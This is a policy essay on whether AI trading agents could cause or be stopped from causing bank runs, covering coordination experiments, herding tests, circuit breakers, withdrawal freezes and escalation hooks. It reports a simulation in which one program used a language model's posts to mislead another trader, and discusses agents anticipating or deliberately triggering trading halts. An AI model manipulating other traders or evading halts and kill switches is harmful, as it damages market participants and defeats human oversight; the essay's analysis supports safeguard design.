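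Private information may make behaviour more predictable, as Anand and colleagues suggest, but it does not prevent runs. Their formula gives a tipping point of about 0.57, so investors with nearly exact readings of a fund's strength will all redeem when it is 0.55, although each would earn 1.10 if they all stayed. With readings accurate to within 0.01, both the language model and the trial-and-error learners switched abruptly between staying and redeeming near the tipping point, much as Danielsson and Uthemann's model predicts. With the rougher readings, the learners redeemed more than the theory predicts.

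### Attacks on a currency

Agents that learn by trial and error also readily act together when a crisis is profitable. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) has two Q-learning traders choose between attacking a currency's fixed exchange rate and doing nothing. An attack costs 18. A successful attack earns more when the currency is under more pressure, but at most levels of pressure, an attack succeeds only if both traders take part. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the game.

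When the pressure stayed constant, so that the traders could learn it, they nearly always attacked together if success paid more than about 36, twice the cost, and almost never did if it paid less. This is again the point at which a trader would switch if it assumed the other was equally likely to attack or not. People were less consistent in an experiment by Kim and Palfrey that Yang cites. Pairs chose the same action only about 60% of the time, and they attacked in only a fifth of those cases.

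Officials would need different kinds of persuasion in the two games. A run on a sound fund makes every investor poorer, so an official can truthfully say that waiting is in their interest, as the New York Fed told the banks that had lent to South Korea. Because a successful attack on a currency makes both traders richer, an official who wanted them to hold back would have to offer a favour or rely on their fear of the consequences.

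Yang also tested shared information, the closest any of these games comes to an official announcement. Both traders saw the same rough reading of the pressure instead of separate ones. In earlier experiments, a shared reading made people's behaviour more predictable because they used it as a common reference point. In Yang's test, a shared reading made the learners less predictable, since the level at which they began to attack varied more from session to session. They attacked less often with a shared reading than with separate ones when readings were very inaccurate, but slightly more often when readings were good.

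Yang concludes that the learners treat meaningless noise as information, because they attacked whatever value an irrelevant public signal took. But the average payoff from success in that game was 50, well above 36, so a learner that ignored the signal would also have attacked every time. The version with private noise is better evidence, because some learners attacked when the meaningless number was low and held back when it was high.

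### Do language models copy each other?

In the fund game, the investors all decide at once, so they cannot copy each other. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), studied copying in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating a 2009 experiment whose players were 32 finance professionals. In the simplest version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader herds if it ignores its own hint and follows the earlier trades.

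Hansen and Lee used 32 simulated traders in four sessions of eight rounds and averaged the results of four language models. In a second version of the game, the asset's value might not have changed at all, and the price responded more slowly to trades. The breakdown by model, which Hansen and Lee (2026) presented at a Bank of Finland conference, shows how often traders followed their own hints:

| Traders | Value certain to have changed | Value may not have changed |
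|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 46% | 51% |
| Average of the four models | 61% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38% | 89% |

None of the models herded in either version. When they ignored their hints and traded anyway, they went against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders might cause fewer price bubbles than people do. But the models varied widely around the average, and two of the four followed their hints less often than the professionals did in the simpler game.

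In the second version, the models also gave up profits by ignoring the crowd. Earlier trades often contained information that the price did not yet reflect, so a trader could earn more by following them. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded profitably in 47% of their decisions. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so they might not be as reluctant to herd outside the laboratory. The models also responded to colour, following their hints 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When the researchers swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and a quarter of decisions were plain errors.

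In a conference discussion that shares the paper's title, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu points out that almost all the information available to a real AI agent is public. It is therefore unclear what private hint an agent in an actual market could fall back on. Liu adds that finance professionals may have changed since the original experiment.

This game has a more basic limitation as a model of bank runs, because other people's trades matter only as clues to what the asset is worth. In a run, withdrawals directly reduce what is left for those who stay. An agent that never copies anyone may still run because it has correctly worked out that enough others are likely to leave.

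Other market simulations give a less reassuring picture of language models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put 14 advanced models into a simulated auction market and found that they expected recent price trends to continue, as human investors often do, and traded on those expectations more consistently than people. Different instructions could change this behaviour. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran markets of six agents for 50 periods and found that different language models behaved very differently under the same rules. Officials would most need to know how agents behave when markets are under stress, but according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether agents rely more on what others are doing in those conditions.

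### Human firms also misjudge each other

The Bank of England has run a comparable exercise with real firms. In 2023 and 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would respond to a sudden market shock, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024). The main shock was a jump in the interest rates on UK government and corporate bonds. The firms first described in November 2023 how the shock would affect them and what they would do, according to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. The Bank then ran a second round that accounted for how their first answers interacted, and published its conclusions in November 2024. It launched another two-round exercise, on private markets, in December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory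 scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025).

The Bank of England (2024) reported that the first exercise revealed several mismatches in what firms expected of each other. In one, funds and other non-banks overestimated how much cash they could obtain, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*. A fund might plan to get through a crisis by borrowing from a bank that does not intend to lend. The 30 copies of DeepSeek's model had a similar problem. Each had a sensible plan, but the plans relied on guesses about the other copies that could not all be right.

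Adding a second round to the fund game would not always help. Suppose half of the 30 investors planned to redeem and an official told everyone so. In a fund with a strength of 0.60, staying would still pay about 1.07, so those who planned to leave would do better to stay. At a strength of 0.55, staying would pay only about 0.98, so the announcement would give the other half a reason to leave too. An official who can see everyone's plans therefore has to decide whether to publish them right away or first secure some promises in private.

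### Would agents respond to an official's request?

None of these games includes an official who asks the players to wait, and no published experiment appears to have tested such a request, or a reassurance, on AI agents during a run. Sophia Kazinnik, who co-wrote the fund study, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) that one goal for later work was to test redemption fees, withdrawal limits and penalties. These all change what a player earns by leaving, while a request changes only what the players expect of each other.

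A Q-learning program of the kind in these studies cannot read a message. Its designers could add "an official has asked for calm" to the conditions it observes, but this would not guide its choices until it had learned from many simulated crises whether staying is rewarded when an official has made the request. If the other programs ignored the request during training, this one would learn to ignore it too.

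Language models can read an official's request, and the fund game gives some reason to think that such a request could work. The copies that stayed were those that assumed the others would stay, and officials try to make firms believe the same thing. At a strength of 0.55, a credible statement that 16 investors had promised to stay would make staying the better choice for the rest, and the model was good enough at arithmetic to work this out. It might still treat the promises as unreliable, or the message as not coming from an official.

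Indirect evidence suggests that outside text strongly influences language models. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' stock recommendations matched those of professional analysts more often when the material included the analysts' ratings, with agreement rising above 90% for many models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that weak cues that barely change people's choices affect models much more. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment, which began with groups of 50 agents, where agents tended to adopt whichever of two arbitrary opinions was more common around them. An official who had already won over most of the market might therefore find the remaining agents easy to persuade.

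*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates a bank run with a language model standing in for human depositors, who can read each other's posts and then withdraw or stay. Depositors without deposit insurance were much more likely to withdraw. The model thus responded to a government's standing promise to pay, but unlike a request to wait, that promise also removes the depositors' loss.

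*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) is the nearest test of an instruction from a coordinator, though it studied agents working together on software and consulting tasks, not runs. The teams behaved more safely when a coordinator published a safety specification, while group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. This suggests that one clear statement from a recognised source can improve agents' behaviour more than discussion among them. But agents on a team share a task, whereas the agents of rival banks may each gain by withdrawing first.

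An agent that responds readily to messages can also respond to misleading ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which one trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social media feed. The program learned to use the posts to mislead another trader that followed market sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%. Someone who had bet on a bank's failure could try the same with a forged warning. A firm would want its agents to verify the source of an official message before acting on it, but none of these experiments included such a check.

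### From small games to real markets

The fund game has 30 active players and the currency game has two. The investors in the fund cannot phone each other, make promises or wait to see who moves. The results are therefore weak evidence of how fast a run would develop or whether a standstill would hold. They are better evidence of how a given kind of software chooses when its best move depends on what others do. But a finding about language models based on three rounds with one model needs to be repeated with other models, because Hansen and Lee's four models differed widely on a much simpler task.

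The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 date from 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer of the errors that appeared when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. They might still split in the fund game, because the copies that disagreed had not miscalculated. The instructions didn't tell the copies that the other investors were the same model. An agent that knew this might conclude that the others would reason as it did, and that all of them would do better by staying. In a real market, where many firms may buy models from the same few suppliers, agents could plausibly know this.

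The absence of real money may matter less than it does in experiments with people. When Hansen and Lee told the models that each unit of profit was worth £1 million, the share of decisions that followed the private hint fell only from 97% to 95%. The games leave out the firm around the agent, with its trading limits, its instructions and a treasurer who can step in. They also leave out the mix of trial-and-error learners, language models and people that a real market would contain, which Kazinnik names as another subject for future work.

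These results still give supervisors a reason to find out what kind of AI each firm uses. Anand and colleagues recommend doing so, along with adding safeguards such as circuit breakers that work for any kind. An official who faced trial-and-error learners would have to reach the people who control them, because addressing the programs would be pointless. With language models, the official might have more options but would find it harder to judge how many promises were needed.

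Central banks have started running their own tests. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was working with authorities abroad on how AI agents might affect trading, focusing on herding that could make sell-offs worse (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The project's partners are the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike, according to its web page (BIS, 2026, *Project Logos*). As of June the page listed no results and did not mention testing how the models respond to a message from a central bank.

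## Can mandated pauses give people time to coordinate?

A mandated pause is a rule that stops or delays certain actions for a set time. It doesn't require anyone's consent, so it can hold back both a trial-and-error learner that cannot read an official's message and a language model that might ignore one. But people designed most existing pauses to let buyers and sellers find each other again, and few to allow time for negotiations. The pauses also vary enormously in length.

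| Pause | What stops | What sets it off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures pause in Chicago (2010) | Trades in one contract | Orders that would move the price too far at once | 5 seconds |
| US single-share pause | Trades in that share | Price stuck at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | All shares and share options | S&P 500 index down 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |
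| US derivatives stay | Ending contracts with a failed bank because it failed | The authority takes over the bank | Until 5 p.m. on the next business day |
| Limit on fund withdrawals | Redemptions, wholly or in part | A rule or the manager's decision | Days to years |
| Bank holiday | Withdrawals and most payments | A government order | Days to weeks |

### Pauses in trading

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988. The presidential task force on the October 1987 crash had pointed out that disorder interrupts trading anyway, and it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, traces the rules since then. At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12% at the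 time) and for two hours if it fell 400. In 1996 the exchanges cut these halts to 30 and 60 minutes because computers had made it easier to handle large volumes of one-sided orders. The rules adopted in 2012 cut the basic halt to 15 minutes.

The standard US halt is therefore a quarter of its original length. The shorter halt makes sense if its purpose is to match orders, but the time bankers need to check a troubled borrower's positions and agree on a rescue has not fallen as much since 1988.

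An individual US share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Hong Kong instead lets trading continue within a band for five minutes, according to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026).

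### Pauses in withdrawals

Fund managers can often cap, delay or suspend withdrawals. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and many companies use them like bank accounts. Under US rules adopted in 2014, such a fund could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days if the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total assets.

Governments can also close the banks. President Roosevelt shut every bank in the United States on Monday 6 March 1933. That Thursday, Congress passed an emergency law that let the Federal Reserve supply reopened banks with as much currency as they needed. Officials decided which banks were sound enough to open first, and Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on Sunday evening. The first banks opened the next morning, and within two weeks people had brought back more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

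The closure alone would not have done this. When a pause ends, each firm faces the same choice to run or stay, unless somebody has used the time to change the system's strength or what firms expect of each other. Roosevelt's officials changed both within a week.

### The stay on derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. If one party fails, the other can usually end the contract and take the collateral. William McDonough feared that dozens of firms would do this to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) at once, and most of Lehman Brothers' trading partners did it in 2008.

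US law already delayed such terminations when an insured bank failed, and in 2010 Congress extended the delay to other large financial companies. The authority that takes over the failed firm has until 5 p.m. on the next business day to move the contracts to a healthy firm or to a temporary "bridge" company. Trading partners can end their contracts because of the failure only if the authority doesn't move them in time. The authority must transfer all of the failed firm's contracts with a given partner or none of them, so it cannot keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest. The European Union and the UK have similar delays.

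Authorities created this pause to give themselves time to arrange a deal. A takeover on a Friday evening gives them nearly three days, but one at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday gives them 23 hours. A foreign court might have refused to apply another country's pause to contracts governed by local law, so in 2014, 18 large banks agreed to accept such pauses in their contracts with each other. Regulators later made similar terms compulsory for the biggest banks.

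The stay has gaps, which an AI agent would find as easily as a lawyer would. Partners can still end a contract if the failed bank misses a payment, so the authority needs cash from the first hour. The stay also does not oblige anyone to make new loans or trades. It would not normally cover a hedge fund, so Archegos's brokers could still have sold as they did. No authority has yet tried it on a firm with as many derivatives as Lehman had.

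### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 S&P 500 futures contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow fell about 9% before rebounding within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker then required a 10% fall, so the exchanges did not halt share trading.

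At 28 seconds past 2.45, computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trades in the futures contract for five seconds. According to IFM, an educational body for the futures industry, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, interest in buying had grown, and the price began to recover. Six minutes later, the fund manager's program was still selling as the price rose.

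Those five seconds were too short for a phone call, so this famous success for a trading pause involved no persuasion. The pause may have worked by giving other traders and their programs time to place buy orders. The price might also have recovered without it, since a pause that starts during a steep fall will often start near the bottom. The pause did little for individual shares. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2.40 p.m. price, some of them to a single cent, according to the MWCB Working Group.

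The programs in that market were also simple by today's standards. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every futures trade and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. An AI agent might use the same five-second pause to revise its plan. Even at the time, an advisory committee to the US regulators warned that such a short pause might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

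### The magnet effect

If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it begins and so cause it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect without assuming that anyone panics. An investor caught in a halt cannot sell when bad news arrives, so holding shares becomes riskier as the price nears the level that triggers one. Some investors sell to avoid that risk, and the price has to fall further before anyone will buy from them, which brings the halt closer.

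The researchers then measured how trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 changed with the distance to the next trigger. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the trigger came closer, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. This method has the advantage of not relying on the few days when a halt occurred. However, a market that has already fallen 6% would probably be turbulent without a breaker too, which makes the breaker's effect hard to isolate.

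In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The market reached both limits on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities dropped the breaker after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

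The United States had made a similar mistake. Its circuit breakers were first used on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3.06 p.m., and by 3.30 the Dow was down about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30% the following April. The MWCB Working Group notes that traders may have sold faster after the first halt because the second trigger was so close and would stop them from trading until morning. China set its two limits even closer together, which gave anyone still holding shares after the first halt a strong reason to sell in the next few minutes.

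Something similar happened in money market funds in March 2020. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Lei Li and colleagues, 2021) documents that investors left some funds faster as those funds approached the 30% line at which they could stop withdrawals, even though no fund had yet done so. The Securities and Exchange Commission removed that power in 2023.

### The US halts of March 2020

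As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered the circuit breaker on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The first three halts began within six minutes of the opening. The one on 16 March began after one second, before most of the index's stocks had started trading.

The MWCB Working Group judged that the halts had worked as intended. All 9,000-plus listed securities stopped trading promptly, every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price swings soon subsided. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2% on the four days, so on three of them it finished below the level at which trading had stopped. The wider sell-off continued until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy government bonds without a set limit.

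Hui Chen of MIT, lead author on the magnet-effect study, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of breaking down before the halts and would probably have been fine without them. If that is right, the calm afterwards is weak evidence that the breaker worked. The exchanges' evidence is also weaker because they were assessing their own rules.

The four days also don't settle the argument about the magnet effect. The Working Group found no sign of it, since the index turned back after falling 6.07% on 11 March, and after falling 12.18% on 16 March, short of the second trigger. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But on three of the four days, most of the bad news had come overnight, and traders had hardly any time to rush between the opening and the halt. The Chinese and American designs also differ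 in how long they can stop trading, and a trader who expects a 15-minute halt has less reason to hurry than one who expects to be stuck until the next day.

Each time one of these halts looked likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call and emailed a standing list of people at the exchanges, regulators and clearing houses. The call stayed open until everything was trading again. CME did not receive the share market's automatic halt signal, so its staff listened for the announcement on the call and stopped futures trading manually. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded.

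A minute is very quick for a group of institutions. They managed it because they had agreed beforehand who would be on the line and what each would do. The people on McDonough's calls in 1998 had to work out both from scratch.

### A pause aimed at software

South Korea's "sidecar" suspends program trading, in which software trades whole baskets of shares, for five minutes when futures on the main KOSPI 200 index move at least 5% and stay there for a minute. Futures trading and ordinary orders from individual investors continue. Such a pause might seem ideal for a market full of AI agents, since it would slow the software and leave people free to act.

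Korea used its sidecar often enough in 2026 to provide a messy test. By 23 September the KOSPI market had had 49 sidecars, counting those for sharp rises as well as falls, compared with 26 in all of 2008 (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar until the full circuit breaker stopped all trading. Lee reports that critics argue investors may rush to place orders as the trigger approaches, and that orders may pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards. Others replied that share prices had been far too high and would have fallen under any rules.

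On 6 November, after a slump in American technology shares, the KOSPI fell more than 8% and the exchange halted all trading for 20 minutes at 9.03 a.m. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange also imposed a sidecar at 9.34, shortly after trading resumed.

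These pauses did not stop prices from falling, though nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them. It would also be hard to define which trades a sidecar for AI agents should cover. Ordinary orders that an agent placed in one stock at a time might not count as program trading, and a firm could have a person submit trades that an agent had chosen.

### What a pause does to the crisis threshold

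Danielsson and Uthemann's formula shows both why a pause might help against fast agents and how it could fail. In their model, AI investors who try to run always get out, while humans do so only with probability *p*, so the crisis threshold, θ*, rises with the AI share of investors, µ. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Suppose a pause cuts the AI investors' chance of getting out from 1 to *q*. The threshold becomes:

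θ* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µq]

As before, c is the cost of staying and b is what staying earns if there is no crisis. The table assumes that half the investors are AI and that p is 0.6.

| Situation | q | c/b | Crisis threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A pause that nobody foresees | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The pause works, but investors fear being trapped | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
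| AI investors leave before the pause | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| AI investors leave first, and the rest fear being trapped | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

An unexpected pause cancels the agents' advantage, and the threshold falls back to 0.30, the same as if all the investors were human. A system with a resilience of 0.35 then survives instead of failing. The pause also makes the official's task easier. At a resilience of 0.25, a standstill needs commitments from more than 58% of the market instead of more than 69%.

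Anticipation can undo this in two ways. If agents foresee the pause and leave before it starts, q returns to 1 and the pause achieves nothing. The prospect of a pause also makes staying more costly for everyone, because an investor who cannot sell may miss a payment or be unable to protect itself against further losses. If this raises c/b from 0.5 to 0.6, a pause that starts before the agents leave is still worthwhile, at 0.36, but one that starts after they leave makes the system more fragile than no pause would.

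The formula does not cover what happens when the pause ends. It also treats q as something the authority can set, but in practice q would depend on how well the agents could predict the halt.

### Would AI agents get round a halt?

Breeden asks whether markets with AI agents need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models cause a meltdown. She raises this as a question for the Bank of England's simulations and does not propose a particular rule.

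Danielsson and Uthemann accept that trading halts have contained the price swings that high-frequency programs cause. They doubt that halts will work as well against AI, because an agent could anticipate the rule and avoid it by trading in several markets. For example, an agent that expected a halt in a bank's shares might sell the shares of similar banks, buy insurance against the bank's default and withdraw its deposits before the share price moved far enough to trigger the halt.

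Brunnermeier goes further and expects agents to exploit the halts. They might intensify the rush towards a trigger, set off a halt to freeze out rivals, or take positions that profit from the auction that restarts trading. He still sees value in halts because they give people time to understand what is happening and let slower investors come in as buyers.

None of these economists has tested agents against a halt, and the tricks would be easier in some markets than in others. To set off the US market-wide breaker, an agent would have to push the S&P 500 down 7%, which is more than almost any firm could afford. Triggering a halt in a thinly traded share overnight would be much easier. Korea's critics think people may rush towards a trigger even without AI, so the concern about anticipation, at least, does not depend on agents being unusually clever.

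Brunnermeier himself proposes dividing the market permanently into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for the fast orders that AI agents dominate. If the fast venue broke down, people could keep trading in the slow one, and regulators could temporarily let essential business move there. The slow venue would also keep human traders in practice. He compares the idea to the watertight compartments of a ship, and admits that it would make markets less efficient on ordinary days.

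A slow venue would appeal to officials because it would not require anyone to predict a crisis. Trading there would always leave time to think, so traders would have no reason to rush to buy or sell before a pause began. But the same shares would trade in both venues, so during a crash in the fast one, everyone in the slow one would immediately see what their shares were now worth. Buyers there might withdraw. Many firms would also have money in both venues, and a firm that lost heavily in one would have to raise cash in the other. It is not obvious how to stop losses spreading between two markets in the same share.

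He also suggests random clearing times to make collusion between agents harder. Randomizing the trigger for a halt might help too, since an agent cannot time its exit to a trigger it does not know. But it could also make nervous investors leave earlier.

### What would have to stop

When a pause covers only one market, sellers move to another. In March 2020, even with the exchanges on the same call, futures traded for a minute after shares had stopped, and the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. CME has since aligned its overnight price limits with the 7% trigger for shares. But *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the large trading firm Optiver, points out that the coordinated US rules did not cover the hours before and after the regular session. Such a gap becomes more serious as exchanges move to 23-hour trading.

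Borders create a similar problem. Michigan closed its banks in February 1933, three weeks before Roosevelt declared a national bank holiday, and depositors in other states withdrew money from their banks while they still could. By the time of the national holiday, most states had already closed or restricted their banks. Today a trading halt in Seoul does not stop traders in New York from selling funds that hold Korean shares, and no authority can close the market in bitcoin.

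Payments matter most in a bank run. Nasdaq stopped trading in the shares of Silicon Valley Bank's parent on the morning of Friday 10 March 2023, but the run on the bank had begun the day before. Halting share trading does not stop wire transfers. It can also worsen a shortage of cash, because a clearing house will still demand payment on a losing position from a firm that cannot sell its shares to raise the money. The firm then has to sell something else or draw on its bank, which moves the run to that other market or to the bank.

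A pause meant to stop a run by AI agents would therefore need to cover shares, futures, options, funds, and large payments in several countries at roughly the same time, and no single authority has the power to order that.

### How long the talking takes

Most trading halts are far too short for a negotiation. A halt may last only 15 minutes, whereas the LTCM rescue took five days even after officials had noticed the problem, and the simpler request to keep lending in October 1987 took about a day. Only a fall of 20%, which closes US markets until the next day, would give officials a night to negotiate.

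The calls of March 2020 suggest that fifteen minutes might still be enough for firms to confirm what they had already agreed in principle. An official could ask a dozen treasurers on a standing call whether they would keep their existing credit lines open until the evening, provided the treasurers had already discussed that request with their lawyers and boards.

The derivatives stay is much closer to the length of past rescues. LTCM's creditors reached a deal about a day and a half after their first meeting, so a stay that began midweek would be only slightly too short, and one that spanned a weekend would be long enough. But officials had visited the fund before then. An authority that took over a bank without knowing its positions could easily need the whole stay to examine them.

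Authorities could start with a short halt and extend it if they needed more time. China's two-step breaker shows the risk of letting trading resume between halts. Firms that spend the first 15-minute halt worrying about a much longer one will sell before the second begins. It would be safer to extend the first halt before it ends, though investors in other markets would still take the extension as a sign that something was badly wrong.

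### Who bears the cost of a freeze

A pause long enough for serious talks can also hurt people who had no part in the run. When Greece closed its banks for three weeks in the summer of 2015, people could withdraw only €60 a day, and importers struggled to pay foreign suppliers. In the UK, the Woodford Equity Income Fund suspended withdrawals in June 2019 after a county council's pension fund asked for about £263 million back. The fund never reopened, and its roughly 300,000 investors got their money back in instalments, with large losses.

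Investors who had left the Woodford fund in May received the full quoted price. Any freeze favours whoever gets out just before it, and AI agents could make this more unequal, since firms with fast agents would be more likely than slower investors to get out in time. Chen and colleagues find that even an ordinary circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It helps if much of the trading is irrational speculation, but does harm if investors mainly trade to share risks, because it stops them from doing so when they most need to.

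An authority could limit the damage by freezing only large transfers. Households would hardly notice, and the payment records from March 2023 suggest that a few large depositors withdrew most of the money. But many of Silicon Valley Bank's biggest withdrawals came from companies that kept their next payroll there, and a freeze of even a week could have left their staff unpaid.

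## Can agents be made to hand the decision back to a person in time?

A market-wide halt stops everyone, including firms that were doing no harm, but a firm can build a narrower stop into its own agent. One kind is an escalation hook, a point at which the agent must stop and pass the decision to a named person. Another is a kill switch, which is blunter because it immediately shuts off the agent or cancels its orders. Both return control to a person, whom an official can then phone.

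A hook needs a person only for the few actions that could start or worsen a run, so it doesn't require a human in the loop for every action, which Breeden doubts firms can manage. But those few actions may come at night, all at once, and leave very little time to decide.

### From the trigger to the answer

Suppose Bank A keeps $1 billion on deposit at a rival, Bank B, and lets an AI agent manage the money through a payment system that never closes. At 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, after Bank B's shares have fallen 12%, the agent decides to withdraw the whole deposit.

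Bank A could set the hook's trigger by size (any withdrawal above $100 million), by speed (more than $200 million from all banks within an hour) or by unusual conditions (any withdrawal from a bank whose shares have fallen 10% that day). The agent's plan would set off all three. Bank A could also let an alert from the central bank trigger the hook, which could stop the agents of every bank that had agreed to obey the alert before any of them reached its own limit. Size is the easiest trigger to define, but a size limit alone would stop a large routine transfer in a calm week as well as the first move in a run.

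While it waits, the agent has to leave the deposit alone. It also has to avoid anything else that would hurt Bank B, such as selling Bank B's bonds, or the run would take another form. But it should keep making the payments Bank A already owes, because a missed payment could itself start a panic.

The system alerts the treasurer on duty, then her deputy after ten minutes, then the chief risk officer after twenty. Each of them needs written authority to refuse, because alerting a deputy who must first find the boss doesn't help. The central bank could receive the same alerts. Supervisors learned of the run on Silicon Valley Bank only late in the afternoon, and several alerts about one bank within an hour would warn them of a run sooner.

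The treasurer should see one clear question and the facts she needs to answer it. These include how much the agent wants to withdraw, what information prompted the request, what Bank A would lose if Bank B failed overnight, and whether any authority has sent a message. She can approve the withdrawal, refuse it or allow part of it. She would most like to know what the other banks are doing. Her screen can't show her that, but an official might be able to tell her by phone.

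### If nobody answers

The designer also has to decide what the agent does if nobody replies. Suppose many banks have equal deposits at Bank B, and all their agents propose to withdraw them. A share *r* of the treasurers answer in time, and a share *h* of those choose to leave the money there. The share of the money that leaves is r(1 − h) if agents leave deposits in place when nobody replies, and 1 − rh if they withdraw them. The difference is 1 − r, whatever the value of *h*.

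The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that three quarters of the treasurers who answer decide to stay, and that Bank B fails if 40% of the money leaves.

| Treasurers who answer in time | Money that leaves if silence means "hold" | Money that leaves if silence means "withdraw" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 85% (Bank B fails) |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% (Bank B fails) |
| 90% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

During office hours, when nearly everyone answers, Bank B survives under either default. At night, its survival depends on the default. If silence counts as "withdraw", more than 80% of the treasurers have to answer to save the bank, even though most of them would choose to stay.

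If there is a 5% chance that Bank B will fail by morning and Bank A would then lose 40% of its deposit, holding costs Bank A $20 million on average. Bank A would rather be the one bank whose agent withdraws, and it has even more reason to choose "withdraw" if it expects the others to do so. Banks therefore face the same choice between running and staying when they set their agents' defaults. But they set them on a quiet day, when a supervisor has time to ask what the defaults are and argue about them.

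A bank could also let the money out slowly. If nobody answers and every agent withdraws 10% of its deposit an hour, Bank B reaches the 40% mark at midnight, four hours after the first request. At 2.5% an hour, it reaches that mark at noon the next day. That would give officials a night and a morning, about as long as the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management took to agree once 13 of them had gathered.

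### Rules for automated trading

Trading firms in the EU have worked under rules of this kind since January 2018. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any part of them, though the firm does not need a single button. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member's own systems cannot do it, or after a regulator has ordered a suspension.

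The EU rules also require something close to escalation to a person. After a strategy has executed a preset number of times, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may override its limits to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade. Its risk managers must first check the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

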